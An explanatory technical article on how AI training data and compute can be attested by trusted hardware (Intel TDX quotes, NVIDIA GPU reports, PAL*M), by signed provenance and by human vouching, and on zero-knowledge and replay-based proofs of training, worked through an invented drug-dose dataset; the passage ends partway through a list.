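# Attestation of AI training data and compute by hardware, by signature and by people

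## What are the three things called attestation?

Attestation is the act of formally confirming that something is so. In artificial intelligence (AI) development, the word has three technical meanings. Security engineers use it for a report of what code a computer is running, signed by the computer's own hardware. People who distribute software use it for a signed, machine-readable record of where a file came from and how it was made. Auditors and standards bodies use it for a statement by a person or organisation, based on a judgement, that something meets a requirement. Less ambiguous names for these are remote attestation, signed provenance and human vouching.

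Attestation matters for AI because the people who rely on a model rarely see it being made. A developer may buy training data from one company, rent computers from another and sell the finished model to a hospital that has dealt with neither. The hospital is a relying party, meaning someone who uses an attestation to decide what to do. The kind of attestation it receives determines what it can safely conclude. The data behind the model can be wrong even when a signed hardware report and a signed record of origin are both genuine.

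### Hashes, signatures and trusted hardware

A hash, or digest, is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data. The input can be one word or a training set of many terabytes, but the output of a given hash function always has the same length, which is 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. Changing a single character of the input almost certainly changes the hash, so two people can check that they hold the same file by comparing their hashes. This only works if the hash function is sound. MD5, an older function, is not, because an ordinary PC can now produce two different inputs with the same MD5 hash in seconds. Even a sound hash carries no information about the quality of the data. Misplacing a decimal point in a table of drug doses changes the table's hash, but nobody can tell from the two hashes which table is correct.

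A digital signature ties a message to a key. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Only the private key can produce a valid signature, and anyone with the public key can check it. Signing software usually hashes the message and signs the hash, so one short signature can cover an enormous dataset. According to most of the definitions under *digital signature* in the security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a signature authenticates the origin of the data, reveals any later alteration, and makes it hard for the signer to deny having signed. Most of them also add a condition such as "when properly implemented". Someone who steals the private key can make signatures that pass every check. A valid signature also doesn't show that the message is true, because even an honest signer can sign a false statement.

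A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor, or a whole virtual machine, that the hardware isolates from the machine's owner and operating system. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs on a shared physical one. The Confidential Computing Consortium (2022), an industry group, says a TEE gives some assurance of data integrity, data confidentiality and code integrity. *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, explains that data stays encrypted in the machine's ordinary memory. The processor reads the data, decrypts it with a key that belongs to the running program, works on it where other software cannot reach it, and encrypts the result before writing it back. An administrator at the cloud company who inspects the memory should see only encrypted data. However, ANSSI judges the protection too weak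 against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks, and the hardware makers do not promise to resist physical attacks.

"Integrity" in these definitions means that nobody has altered the data or code without authority. Data that was wrong from the start still has integrity in this sense if nobody has altered it since.

### The definitions

NIST's *attestation* entry in the same glossary shows how ambiguous the word is. In one definition, a device supplies a digital signature for a set of measurements stored securely in hardware, and whoever asked for them validates both the signature and the measurements. A measurement here is a hash that trusted hardware or software takes of code, configuration or data when the machine loads or uses it. Another definition is the issue of "a statement, based on a decision", that something fulfils specified requirements. The entry also has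 a definition about the devices people use to log in, which has little to do with training data.

In hardware, attestation means remote attestation. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Attestation Framework* (2025), a specification from an industry body that sets standards for security hardware, describes it as a process for determining that a device is authentic, has a known configuration and runs known software without unauthorised modifications. Whoever checks the device compares its measurements with the expected ones, called reference values, which come from someone they trust. If the values match, the machine is running the expected program, though that program may not do anything sensible.

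Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, who standardised the vocabulary, write in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* of verifying that a system is in a good state, and add in brackets "for some value of 'good'". They also distinguish trustworthiness, a quality of the system, from trust, a choice that someone else makes about it. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) similarly says that a software hash becomes meaningful only once someone can tie it to something real, such as an audit. An earlier definition from the same group was looser, and described attestation as vouching for the accuracy of information. A reader could easily miss that this information was a platform's description of itself.

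*Hardware-Enabled Security*, a NIST draft by Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll (2026), describes a typical use of remote attestation in AI. Its prototype keeps an AI model encrypted on a cloud machine. A separate service releases the decryption key only after the machine shows, by remote attestation, that it is running a properly configured TEE. The decrypted model then processes sample health data. This protects the model and the data from theft and tampering, but it doesn't check whether the health data is accurate.

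Software distributors had the different problem of showing that a file on a download server is the one its makers meant to publish. An industry specification called SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) addresses it. SLSA's *Software attestations* page defines an attestation as an authenticated statement about one or more software artifacts, "not to be confused with a remote attestation in the trusted computing world". An artifact is any fixed blob of data, usually identified by its hash, so a dataset or a file of model weights can be one.

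A bare signature on a file is hard to interpret. It might mean "we made this" or "this is fit for use", so the signer and the reader have to agree in advance which it means. A SLSA attestation avoids this problem by including an explicit claim, in a part called the predicate, so the signature shows only who made the claim. When the claim is about where, when and how someone produced the file, the result is signed provenance.

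The SLSA specification also acknowledges that SLSA does not show whether programmers followed secure coding practices and does not deal with organisations that set out to produce malicious software. Its example of the second gap is SpySheriff, a malicious program whose makers offered it as protection against spyware. A flawless provenance record for SpySheriff would have correctly identified its makers but would not have shown that the program was malicious.

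The definition of attestation as a "statement, based on a decision" comes from ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for testing, inspection and certification. Attestation here is the last step of a procedure. Someone collects samples and tests or inspects them. Someone then reviews whether that work was suitable and adequate, and uses the review to decide whether the thing fulfils its requirements. If it does, the attestation is the issuing of a statement saying so. The issuing body can later withdraw the statement, and the assurance it gives is not in itself a legal guarantee.

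ISO/IEC include data among the things that people can assess in this way, and a requirement can be any stated need or expectation. People can therefore vouch for things that a measurement or an origin record doesn't establish. For example, a pharmacist can assess a dataset against the requirement that "every dose agrees with the current national formulary". "The supplier follows a documented review procedure" is also a requirement, but a supplier could meet it and still sell a file full of errors, so a relying party has to read the requirement as well as the verdict. Much human vouching is also far less formal than the standard describes. A doctor who skims a file and tells a colleague that it looks fine has vouched for it without a sampling plan or a review.

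### First, second and third parties

Vouching rests on judgement, so it matters who is judging and what they stand to gain. NIST's *Software Supply Chain Security Guidance* sorts attestations by who makes them. In first-party attestation, or self-attestation, the software producer states that it follows the required practices. In second-party attestation, the purchaser makes that statement about the producer. In third-party attestation, or certification, an independent body makes it.

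The ISO/IEC definitions are a little stricter than everyday usage. A third party must be independent of the provider and have no user interest in what is being assessed. An outside consultant who carries out an internal audit on the provider's behalf and under its control still counts as a first party.

NIST also distinguishes an attestation from an artifact. In its guidance, an artifact is a piece of evidence, such as a log, vulnerability scan or test result, while in SLSA it is the file that a statement is about. An attestation gives the buyer a conclusion, which artifacts can help the buyer check. A federal agency can ask a supplier for both.

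The US government has tried self-attestation on a large scale. Federal agencies had to obtain a standard form from software producers before using certain third-party software, according to Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026). In January 2026 the White House budget director withdrew the requirement. Vought (2026), in the memorandum *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, called the processes behind it "unproven and burdensome" and said that they put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Agencies may still use the form. The memorandum does not report how many of the producers' statements were false, so it is evidence that the government lost faith in a uniform requirement, but little evidence of how honest or careful the producers were.

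### Origin, process and content

Someone who wants to rely on training data can ask about its origin (where it came from), its process (what people and programs did to it afterwards) and its content (whether it is correct). Content correctness means that the data is true or meets its specification, whatever its origin.

Official guidance on AI data treats them as separate tasks, though it does not use these labels. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and five other agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends hashes to detect alteration, a signature on each revision by the person who made it, and a log of the data's path through a system. It also warns that data from third parties may contain inaccurate information, by accident or through malice. Hashing a file does not detect such material, and the guidance separately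 recommends that whoever takes in a dataset first check for it as far as possible.

The same guidance suggests that buyers require a formal certification from dataset providers, "attesting that their systems are free from known compromised data". This is human vouching, and it covers only "known" compromised data, so a supplier who never looked for bad data could sign it truthfully.

Signed answers about origin and process also need some caution. Content Credentials are signed provenance records for images, video and other media. C2PA, the standards coalition behind them, says explicitly that they involve no judgement on whether the provenance information is "true". A reader can check that the record is well formed, that nobody has tampered with it and that the signer is on a list of trusted parties, but the signer may still have been mistaken about where the picture came from.

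Where data came from and how it was processed are still indirect evidence of whether it is correct. A dose copied from a current formulary is more likely to be right than one copied from an anonymous web forum, and a script that converts milligrams to micrograms can introduce errors into a correct file. The strength of this evidence depends on how often the source or script has been wrong before.

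### A file of drug doses

In an invented example, a supplier sells a developer a file of 10,000 question-and-answer pairs on drug doses. Each question describes a patient and a drug, and each answer gives an amount. The amount is wrong in 300 of the pairs, or 3%. These errors were in the file when the supplier sold it, and neither the supplier nor the developer knows about them. The developer uses the file to fine-tune a model, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, specialised set of examples. A hospital is thinking of buying the model.

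The hospital would want to know which company supplied the pairs, who wrote the answers, and which edition of which reference work they used. It would also want to know which model the developer started from, what training code ran, and whether the developer trained on that exact file or added and dropped pairs. Most of all, it would want to know whether the doses are right. If it couldn't get a direct answer, it would ask who checked them, how many of the 10,000 they looked at, what they compared them with, and who paid for the check.

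Whether someone is the first, second or third party depends on what is being assessed. If the developer checks the file and states that the doses are correct, that is second-party attestation, because the developer is the file's buyer. If the same developer states that the finished model is safe to use, that is first-party attestation, because the developer is the model's seller.

The hospital would also have to test what the model tells its doctors, separately from checking the file. A fine-tuned model may repeat some of the 300 wrong answers but not others, and it may get doses wrong that the file had right. Correcting every pair would therefore remove only one source of error.

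## What does remote attestation prove about a training run?

The hospital can use remote attestation to answer three of its questions about the drug-dose model: what training code ran, which model the developer started from, and whether the developer trained on the supplier's exact file. To answer the second and third, the training program must hash the models and the data while it runs. An ordinary attestation covers a virtual machine as it starts up, which is enough to answer only the first.

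### The protocol

Birkholz and colleagues divide the work among three main roles. The attester is the machine that reports on itself, here the server the developer rents for fine-tuning. The verifier checks the report, and could be a security firm the hospital hires. The relying party is the hospital. One organisation can take several roles, so a hospital with the right staff could do its own verification.

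The verifier starts the exchange by sending a nonce, an unpredictable number that the attester has to include in the signed report. Without the nonce, the developer could replay an old report from a day when the server was running the right software. A matching nonce shows that the machine signed the report after the verifier chose the number, but the measurements in the report may be much older than the signature.

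The attester then measures its own software. The measuring component has to be isolated from that software, because malicious code could otherwise report the hash of harmless code. Many machines measure their software in layers. Code in read-only memory hashes the bootloader (the program that loads the operating system) before starting it, the bootloader hashes the core of the operating system before starting that, and so on.

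The chip uses a protected key to sign the measurements and the nonce together, which produces the quote. To check whose key it is, the verifier follows a chain of certificates, which are signed statements that a public key belongs to a particular holder. The chain ends at the chip maker, which Birkholz and colleagues call an endorser because it vouches that the key belongs to one of its genuine chips. Remote attestation therefore requires the verifier to trust the chip maker about its own products.

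If the signature and certificates are valid, the verifier compares the measurements with the reference values and sends the result to the relying party, which applies its own policy. For example, the verifier might report that the chip is genuine but two months behind on security updates. The hospital would then have to decide whether that is good enough.

### What an Intel quote and an NVIDIA report contain

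Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) provide a TEE in the form of a whole virtual machine, known as a trust domain. The TDX attestation specification from Intel (2023) sets out the fields of a quote. These are the ones that matter most for a training run:

| Field | Contents | Source of the expected value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MRSEAM | Hash of the TDX module, the software that enforces the isolation | Intel |
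| MRTD | Hash of the virtual machine's initial contents | Whoever built the virtual machine |
| RTMR0 and RTMR1 | Start-up measurements, including the operating system's core | Vendor of the virtual machine's firmware |
| RTMR2 and RTMR3 | Measurements that the operating system and other programs add while running | Operating system vendor and owner of the workload |
| TDATTRIBUTES | Security settings, including debug mode | The verifier's policy |
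| REPORTDATA | 64 bytes that the program inside chooses | Depends on the program: a nonce, a public key or a hash of some data |

A verifier should check separately whether debug mode is on, because it lets the host access the virtual machine's private memory. Intel advises against trusting a virtual machine in debug mode at all.

The processor first produces a report on the virtual machine that only a program on the same processor can check. The quoting enclave, a small isolated program that Intel normally supplies, checks the report and signs it with an attestation key to produce a quote. A second key, unique to the processor, certifies the attestation key, and an Intel certificate authority certifies the second key. Intel's verification library follows this chain, looks for revoked certificates and evaluates how up to date the platform is. It leaves the verifier to compare the virtual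 machine's measurements with expected values. A verifier who only runs the library knows that a genuine TDX machine produced the quote, but not what software it was running.

The start-up measurements don't normally cover the training data. The obvious place for a hash of the dataset is REPORTDATA, a 64-byte field that the signature covers. It has room for only two SHA-256 hashes, so a program with more to report can put a single hash of the whole list there and supply the list separately.

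The hardware signs any 64 bytes that the program puts in REPORTDATA. It doesn't check that they are the hash of a dataset, let alone of the dataset that the program trained on. The verifier has to establish that from the quote's other fields. The measurements identify the program, and someone who has read its code knows what it puts in REPORTDATA. Asokan, in *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations*, suggests thinking of a TDX quote as a "certificate showing that something came from software with a certain hash".

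Most of the arithmetic in training happens on a graphics processor (GPU), which produces its own report. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure for NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Software inside the protected virtual machine sends the GPU a nonce. The GPU returns a report containing the nonce and measurements of its own state, signed with a key it generated at startup. An identity key built into the device certifies that key. The verifier checks the certificates, queries an NVIDIA service for revocations, and reads the GPU's driver and firmware versions from the report. It then fetches NVIDIA's reference values for those versions and compares every measurement with them.

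A valid GPU report shows that a genuine NVIDIA GPU is running in confidential mode with the expected firmware. It contains no hash of a dataset or a model. The verifier also needs evidence that this GPU did the work for this virtual machine, since a developer could otherwise present a quote from one computer with a GPU report from another.

### Attesting the run as well as the start

*VERIFIABLEFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2024) points out that earlier systems for attested training took their measurements when the software was deployed. These typically left out the dataset, which might not have been on the machine yet. The paper studies federated learning, in which several organisations train one model without sharing their data. A participant could pass attestation at the start and then skip an agreed cleaning step in a later round, and a single start-up measurement would not detect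 this.

Administrators can cause a similar problem. Schambach and colleagues note that the administrator of Kubernetes, a common system for managing cloud software, can open a session inside a confidential virtual machine and act there with full privileges. This does not change the start-up measurements, so their own system measures the AI program separately and releases decryption keys only to that program. A verifier relying on start-up measurements would want to know whether anyone can get into the virtual machine after it starts.

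Property attestation also covers the program's inputs and outputs. Asokan and several colleagues first built a system of this kind, called Laminator. It runs inside an enclave of Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), an older technology that isolates a single program. For training, Laminator hashes the dataset, the model's architecture, the training settings and the finished model, and puts the hashes into an attestation. It can also attest to the distribution of an attribute in a dataset, a model's score on a test, and a model's answer to a query.

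According to Asokan, Laminator added an overhead of at most 0.32% to training and 2.05% to analyzing a dataset. But the models were small classifiers for census records, photographs of faces and film reviews, and everything had to stay inside an enclave on the CPU. Large language models need GPUs, and their datasets often don't fit in protected memory.

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to large generative models, using a TDX virtual machine and an NVIDIA H100. The initiator, who wants an operation attested, sends the operation's name, the inputs and a challenge. The virtual machine loads the inputs into protected memory and hashes them there, so nobody can swap a file between the hashing and the use. It then runs the operation and hashes the outputs. The operation, the challenge and both sets of hashes go into REPORTDATA, and the machine produces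 a quote in the usual way.

For fine-tuning, the inputs are the starting model, the dataset, the training settings, the kind of fine-tuning, and the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into pieces for the model). The output is the fine-tuned model. PAL\*M includes the GPU's report among the measurements. The GPU and the virtual machine also set up an encrypted session before work starts, which ties them together. The verifier needs only the hashes, so the developer can keep the data and the model secret.

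The initiator and the verifier can be different parties. This suits the hospital, which may first hear of the model months after training. The developer could act as initiator and keep the quote for later customers, but the hospital can't supply a nonce for a run that has already finished. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest a challenge based on a timestamp, but a date that the developer supplies is weaker evidence than an unpredictable number from the hospital. They also warn that a provider could run a model many times and show only a favourable answer, and in that case they still recommend a nonce from the verifier. Training has a similar problem, because a quote for one successful run doesn't show how many others the developer threw away.

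### Hashing a dataset that stays on disk

If the dataset fits in the virtual machine's protected memory, the program can hash it once while loading it. Nobody outside the virtual machine can change it afterwards, so the hash identifies the data the program trains on.

Large datasets usually stay on disk. The Pile, a collection of training text, is over 800 GB. Common training libraries use memory mapping, which makes a file on disk look like ordinary memory and fetches each record only when the program reads it. The disk is outside the protected area, so a dishonest developer could let the program hash a clean file at the start, then change some records before the program reads them for training. The quote would then contain the hash of the clean file, even though the model was trained on the altered records.

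The program therefore has to hash each record as it reads it for training. The simplest method would be a running hash, in which each step hashes the previous result together with the next record. But its result depends on the order of the records, and training programs usually read them in random order. Two honest runs over the same file would give different results, and neither would match a reference value calculated in advance.

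PAL\*M uses an incremental multiset hash instead. A multiset is a collection in which the order doesn't matter but the number of copies does. The idea is easiest to see with addition. Suppose that three records have the hashes 17, 42 and 8, and that the program adds up the hashes as it goes:

- first, second, third record: 17 + 42 + 8 = 67
- third, first, second record: 8 + 17 + 42 = 67

If someone changes the second record so that its hash becomes 45, the total is 70 regardless of the order in which the hashes are added. The program only has to store the running total, however large the dataset is.

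Simple addition would be easy to cheat, because an attacker could look for changes that raise one hash by 3 and lower another by 3. PAL\*M multiplies very large numbers instead:

H(M) = ∏ h(b)^(M_b)

Here M is the collection of records, b is one of the distinct records in it, h(b) is that record's hash as a number, and M_b is how many times the record occurs. The multiplication takes place in a finite field, which here means that the program divides by a fixed 2,048-bit prime number after each step and keeps the remainder. The order of multiplication does not affect the result. Finding a different collection with the same product should be infeasible as long as the discrete logarithm, a well-studied mathematical problem, remains hard at this size.

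The product still stays the same if the disk returns record 7 when the program asks for record 2, and later returns record 2 when it asks for record 7. An attacker might gain something from such a swap, because the order of training examples can affect the resulting model. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record together with the number that the program asked for. A swapped record is then hashed with the wrong number, which changes the product.

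The method works only if the program reads every record exactly once. For operations that use part of a dataset, Chantasantitam and colleagues propose a Merkle tree, a branching structure of hashes that lets a program check individual records. Each check takes more work as the dataset grows.

A multiset hash also differs from the ordinary hash that a data supplier would publish, so PAL\*M has a separate operation that reads a dataset, calculates both hashes and attests that they belong to the same data. Another operation attests that a processed dataset came from a particular raw one. A verifier can chain the quotes from the supplier's file through the processed version to the trained model by checking that the output hash in one quote is the input hash in the next.

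### What it costs

Chantasantitam and colleagues timed each operation on a TDX machine with and without PAL\*M, and report an overhead of under 11% for common operations. The last column below gives the extra time as a percentage of the time without PAL\*M. In the rows that use a dataset, the dataset stayed on disk.

| Operation | Without PAL\*M | With PAL\*M | Extra time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
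| Training GPT-2 | 401.2 min | 425.0 min | 5.9% |
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B | 258.1 min | 261.7 min | 1.4% |
| Testing Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice questions | 7.8 min | 8.8 min | 13% |
| Chat session of 50 prompts with Llama-3.1-8B | 227.0 s | 256.2 s | 13% |
| Single prompt to Llama-3.1-8B | 14.5 s | 43.3 s | 198% |
| Calculating the distribution of an attribute in a dataset | 331.7 min | 577.0 min | 74% |

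These percentages are higher than the published ones because Chantasantitam and colleagues divide the extra time by the total time with PAL\*M rather than by the original time. Even by their measure, the overhead is slightly above 11% for the multiple-choice test and the chat session. Attestation adds little time to training and fine-tuning by either measure.

The overhead varies because the multiset hash takes about 2.3 to 2.6 milliseconds per record, whatever the program is doing. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B takes about 311 milliseconds per record, so the hash adds little. Preprocessing takes only about 4 milliseconds per record, so the hash dominates, but a developer needs to attest the preprocessing of a dataset only once. When the dataset fits in memory, the overhead on training falls to 0.014%. The overhead is also high for a single prompt, because the program has to hash the whole model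 to attest one answer.

The table doesn't show the overhead of confidential computing itself, because both columns include it. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured that overhead on a newer machine with eight GPUs and found a 10 to 13% penalty for training, all of it from encrypting the traffic between the GPUs. They work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in the technology, but they made the right comparison by running each test on the same computer with protection on and off.

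Whether the method works for larger training runs is more uncertain than its speed. Chantasantitam and colleagues trained one model from scratch, GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, and fine-tuned models with up to 8 billion parameters, all on one GPU. Developers train the largest models on many thousands of GPUs across many computers, and Chantasantitam and colleagues leave attestation of distributed training to future work. The multiset hashes from different computers can in principle be multiplied together, but nobody has worked out what a verifier should do when some of the computers are compromised. These limitations hardly matter for the hospital's small fine-tuned model.

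### What the formal check covers

Chantasantitam and colleagues also checked the protocol's design with Tamarin, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for possible attacks. The attacker in their model controls the network, the disk and the software that manages the virtual machine. Tamarin confirmed that the keys stay secret, that a verifier accepts only quotes from the genuine quoting enclave, and that the hashes in an accepted quote match the inputs the machine loaded and the outputs it calculated. Tamarin could not automatically check one step about the multiset hash, so they proved it by hand.

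This is good evidence that the design has none of the kinds of logical hole they looked for. It doesn't check the Python code that takes the measurements, where a bug could still produce a wrong hash. The model also simplifies the system by treating the virtual machine and the GPU as a single trusted unit, and by having the program request records in numerical order, although real training programs pick them at random.

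PAL\*M's threat model excludes denial of service, side channels and physical attacks on the hardware, including swapping one GPU for another. Denial of service is the least worrying, since a developer who blocks the protocol gets no quote. Side channels are more serious. They are indirect signs, such as timing, from which an attacker can work out secrets inside the protected area.

### Who and what the verifier has to trust

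The verifier relies first on Intel and NVIDIA to have designed the isolation correctly, to certify only keys that belong to genuine chips, and to revoke certificates when something goes wrong. It also relies on them to protect keys during manufacturing. Birkholz and colleagues observe that some manufacturers generate a device's key elsewhere and copy it onto the device, and that locked doors and limited access may be all that protects the key on the way.

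The verifier can check that the firmware and the TDX module are the versions that Intel and NVIDIA expect, but an expected version may still have an undiscovered flaw. Patches also take time to reach every machine. Intel's library reports when a platform is out of date, and its documentation describes how a verifier can accept such a platform for a grace period.

The signing keys are the weakest point, because whoever steals an attestation key can sign false measurements. Guo and colleagues criticise existing designs for keeping these keys in protected memory, because researchers have repeatedly found side channels that leak secrets from it. They propose an "exclave", which holds no secrets that software can reach and leaves the signing to separate hardware. An attacker who read everything inside an exclave still couldn't forge its reports. A full version needs changes to proprietary hardware,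 but they built a slightly weaker one on existing AMD processors. It slowed training by less than 12%.

In October 2025 academic researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that uses cheap equipment and physical access to a server to obtain valid-looking reports. Intel repeated in its *TEE.fail* (2025) notice that it considers such physical attacks out of scope. How much a report proves therefore depends on who has the server. A developer with machines in its own building has physical access and a reason to want a flattering report. A quote from a large cloud company's data centre is better evidence, if the hospital can establish that the machine is there and that the cloud company isn't helping the developer cheat.

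Finally, the verifier has to trust whoever supplies the reference values. Intel and NVIDIA can supply them for their own components but not for the training program. If the developer writes the program and also supplies its expected hash, a match shows only that the developer ran the program it said it would run. That program might drop every tenth record, or put the hash of one file in REPORTDATA while training on another. The hospital needs someone independent to read the source code, build the virtual machine from it and publish the resulting measurement.

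A verifier also has to know which kind of hardware attestation it has received. Unmitigated Risk's *Attestation, What It Really Proves and Why Everyone Is About to Care*, a practitioner's blog post, distinguishes reports about a key's origin from reports about what code is running. A developer could truthfully show that its signing key was generated inside a secure device without telling the hospital anything about the training run.

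### The drug-dose file

Suppose the developer fine-tunes its model with PAL\*M on the supplier's 10,000 pairs. The file fits easily in protected memory, so one ordinary hash at loading would be enough. If the training library left the file on disk, the multiset hash would add about 24 seconds to roughly 52 minutes of fine-tuning, based on the timings for Llama-3.1-8B.

The hospital's verifier checks the quote and finds that everything matches. If the hardware works as specified, the signing keys are still secret and the reference values are right, the quote supports this sentence:

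> The program with measurement P ran on a genuine Intel TDX processor with a genuine NVIDIA H100 in confidential mode. It fine-tuned the model with hash A on the dataset with hash D, using the settings with hash S, and produced the model with hash B.

The letters mean little to the hospital until someone identifies what they stand for. The supplier can confirm that D is the hash of the file it sold, and the publisher of the starting model can do the same for A. An auditor who has read the training program can vouch for P. If the developer had added or dropped even one pair before training, the hash would differ from D, so the hospital gets a firm answer to its question about the exact file.

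The dataset that D identifies includes the 300 wrong doses. If the supplier had corrected them first, the dataset would have had a different hash, but the quote would have been just as valid. PAL\*M can also attest a test score, which comes closer to showing whether the doses are right, but the program would have to compare the answers with a correct reference.

The hospital must also check that the model it uses is the one with hash B. If the developer delivers the model as a file, the hospital can hash the file itself. If the hospital uses the model over the internet, the developer could be running a different one, so the hospital would need another quote for each session, each with its own nonce.

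## Can a training run be proved without trusted hardware?

A hospital that relies on a quote has to trust Intel, NVIDIA and anyone who can open the server. Researchers have found two ways to avoid trusting the chip makers. In one, the developer produces a mathematical proof that every training step followed the declared rule. In the other, the developer commits to a record of every step, and a checker repeats a random few of them. Replay takes far less computation than a proof, but someone has to make sure that the developer can't tamper with the replay.

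Both approaches attempt a proof of training data, which *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines as any protocol by which a trainer can convince a verifier which data produced a model. The paper's methods include committing to the random seed in advance and looking for traces of temporary overfitting. A model does unusually well on an example for a while after training on it, so a verifier can test whether the trainer used that example. However, *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) points out that a model can show all the expected traces and still have learned from extra, undeclared data. In the second paper's tests, the overfitting method did not reliably detect such additions.

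### Proving every update

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues) defined a version for training that keeps the dataset and the model secret. According to *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025), existing protocols prove that the declared sequence of updates produced the final model from the training data and a random seed.

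The developer first rewrites a training step as equations between whole numbers modulo a large prime. It then commits to the data, the weights and the intermediate values by publishing short fingerprints that fix these values without revealing them. Finally, it proves that the equations hold.

Most of the work in a training step is matrix multiplication, and every entry in a matrix product is a long sum. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain how the sumcheck protocol checks a sum of 2^n terms in n short rounds, so a sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds. In each round, the developer sends a small polynomial and the verifier replies with a random number. The developer's next answer must match the polynomial's value at that number. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, and the random number is typically one of about 2^254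 possibilities, so a developer who sends a false polynomial will almost certainly be caught.

Some functions in a language model are awkward to write as equations. For those, the developer proves that each input-output pair appears in a public table.

The developer usually calculates the "random" numbers by hashing its own earlier messages, so it can finish the proof without a verifier present. The hospital could therefore check the proof months later, without a nonce.

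### Tying the proof to a dataset

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) applies this to fine-tuning with LoRA, a common method that freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA at rank 8 trains two thin matrices and adds their product to the frozen matrix. The two hold 65,536 numbers in total, so the developer has far fewer updates to prove.

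Before training, the developer publishes hashes of the starting model and of a manifest that lists the data sources, sampling rule and training settings. It also publishes the root of a Merkle tree built from the dataset. Each leaf is the hash of one example together with its source, licence and preprocessing details. A registry can record these values so that the developer can't choose them after training.

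For each step, the developer must prove that every example in the batch is a leaf of the tree. Under public sampling, a shared seed determines the batches, so the verifier can work out which examples each step should use. Under private sampling, the proof hides which examples each step used and takes about 6% longer to produce. A proof of membership doesn't by itself show that the developer used every example in the tree.

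Each step's proof also includes hashes of the model before and after the step. The "after" hash of one step must match the "before" hash of the next, so the developer can't skip a step or add an extra one. Software then folds the proofs for all the steps into a single proof, which was about 4.1 MB and took 181 milliseconds to check. When Akgül and colleagues altered the learning rate partway through a run, the proof failed.

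Verifiable Fine-Tuning slightly changes the model. Proof systems work with whole numbers, so the method replaces floating-point arithmetic with fixed-point arithmetic and approximates some functions. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 2.2% at rank 8 and 2.9% at rank 16.

### What the proofs cost

Akgül and colleagues do not name their base model or give its number of parameters, and Xia and colleagues list its size as not reported. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, do give sizes for a similar system:

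| System and model | Time to prove one step | Time to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning, size not stated, rank 8 | 16.8 s | 0.18 s for the whole run |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning, size not stated, rank 16 | 31.2 s | 0.18 s for the whole run |
| zkLoRA, 3 billion parameters | 122 s, plus 156 s for commitments | 1.9 s per step |
| zkLoRA, 13 billion parameters | 249 s, plus 554 s for commitments | 3.7 s per step |

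Without the size of the base model, the proving time in Verifiable Fine-Tuning is hard to compare with zkLoRA's. A zkLoRA step covers one example, while the default batch in Verifiable Fine-Tuning has 64. If the 16.8 seconds covers a full batch, Verifiable Fine-Tuning proves about 460 times as many examples per second as zkLoRA does on its smallest model, even leaving out the time zkLoRA spends on commitments. Verifiable Fine-Tuning ran on two to four GPUs and zkLoRA on one, but that explains only a little of the gap, and a very small base model could explain much more. The zkLoRA figures are a safer guide to the compute needed to prove fine-tuning at a useful scale, which Xia and colleagues put at about 1,000 times the compute for the step itself.

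Suppose the developer fine-tunes a 3-billion-parameter model on the 10,000 drug-dose pairs, one pair per step. At zkLoRA's speed, one GPU would need about 14 days to prove the run, or 32 days if it had to redo all the commitments at every step. A 13-billion-parameter model would take 29 to 93 days. Several GPUs could share the work, because each step has its own proof. A developer might accept this for a medical model updated once a year, but is unlikely to for one updated every week.

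Training all of a model's weights is harder to prove. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) consider it impractical to prove every training step for a large language model. They cite an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes to prove each training iteration for VGG-11, an image classifier. In their method, the developer instead commits to a finished model, an auditor then picks some test text, and the developer proves the model's score on it. The computation needed for this proof doesn't depend on how long training took, but the proof doesn't show which data the developer trained on.

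Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) are more optimistic in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. They propose a design for verifying the pre-training of the largest models by checking the floating-point arithmetic that the GPUs actually performed. They estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months to develop and would slow training by less than 10%. They also list 13 open research and engineering problems, so the design is still a research plan.

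### Replaying a random few steps

Training Witnesses takes the cheaper approach. A recording program runs next to the training program on the developer's computers. Liu and Sharma call its core an attestation engine, although no hardware signs its records, so "recorder" is a less confusing name. At each step, the recorder does the following:

1. It records a sketch of the current weights, a hash of the optimizer's state (the running averages that the training algorithm keeps), and hashes of the batch.
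2. After the training program has updated the model, it records a new sketch and a new hash of the optimizer's state.
3. It calculates a random-looking number from a nonce, the previous record and the entries it has just made.
4. If the number is below a threshold, it runs the step again with the declared update rule and compares the results.
5. It signs the record, which includes a hash of the previous record, with a key that it uses only once.

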